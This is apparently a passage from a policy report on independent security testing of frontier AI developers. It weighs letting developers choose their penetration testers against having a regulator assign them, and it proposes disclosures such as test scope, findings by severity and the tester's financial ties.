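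The developer could still reward or punish the testers through access to its AI models. Screening out firms that depend heavily on those models helps, but the developer might offer access later. The rules could require the developer to give all approved testing firms access on the same terms, and to get the administrator's permission before cutting one off.

The regulator's own interests are harder to control. A government that buys a developer's models for its armed forces, or wants its country to lead in AI, may not want to publish bad news about them, while a government in a dispute with the developer may want to. Separating the jobs of approving testers, assigning them and acting on their reports makes it harder for one official to arrange the result. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the approving body might need protection from political changes and from government salary caps, which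 could stop it from hiring people who understand the reports.

### The case for letting the developer choose

A developer has reason to want strict tests of its own network, since a theft of its weights would hurt it too. It may also know a firm that has worked with the same unusual hardware it uses. If a tester is careless with secrets, the developer can replace the firm that day.

Letting developers choose their testers also makes testing faster and more flexible. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a 20-week test would span two or more releases. A developer that has just moved its weights to a new data centre needs a test within weeks. Developers that choose their testers can also try methods that no regulator has approved yet, which is valuable while nobody agrees on the best way to test these companies. Frontier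 Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) similarly calls for model assessments that are rigorous, secure and "fit-for-purpose", and that support a developer's internal work "where appropriate". The Forum's members would decide what is appropriate, so its view is hardly neutral, but tests do need to fit the system being tested.

Developers may also show more to testers they trust. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. A developer required to accept a tester it did not choose might give only the access the law demands. A regulator that assigned testers could therefore lose this cooperation without being sure of a better report, since nobody has shown by experiment that assigned penetration testers find or report more than chosen ones.

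These are strong reasons for letting developers choose their testers for private advice, but weaker ones when the report is meant to reassure the public. Developers could therefore keep hiring whomever they like and also undergo an assigned test every two or three years. The assigned testers would check whether the private tests had led to real improvements, and developers could still get urgent tests.

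If lawmakers leave the choice entirely to developers, better disclosure could make the reports much more useful to outsiders.

| What the developer discloses | What an outside reader could learn |
|---|---|
| How many tests it ordered that year, and which ones it is describing | Whether it has picked the most flattering report |
| How it chose the tester, how many years it has used the firm, and its share of the firm's income | How much the firm could lose by offending it |
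| Any consulting work, shares or special access to AI models | Other ways it could reward the firm |
| Whether the weights were in scope, how long the attack lasted, where it started and what was off limits | How hard the test was |
| The number of findings at each severity, in the draft and in the final report | How far the ratings moved after the developer commented |
| Evidence the testers asked for and did not get | Which parts nobody outside has checked |
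| How many serious flaws remain unfixed after six months | Whether the company acted on the report |

The testers should also sign a statement that the developer's public summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose this for audits, and it would make the testers share responsibility for a misleading summary. The developer could publish the figures once it had fixed the worst flaws. It could name the testing firm to a regulator immediately, but to the public only after the firm had deleted its files, so that attackers wouldn't know whose computers to search.

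The facts about the test would probably help readers more than the list of financial ties. Readers struggle to adjust for a conflict of interest, but they can see that a test lasted five days and didn't cover the model's weights without estimating anyone's bias.

A developer could promise these disclosures without a new law by writing them into its published framework. From 2028, its auditor in Illinois would then have to check each year whether it had kept the promise, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.
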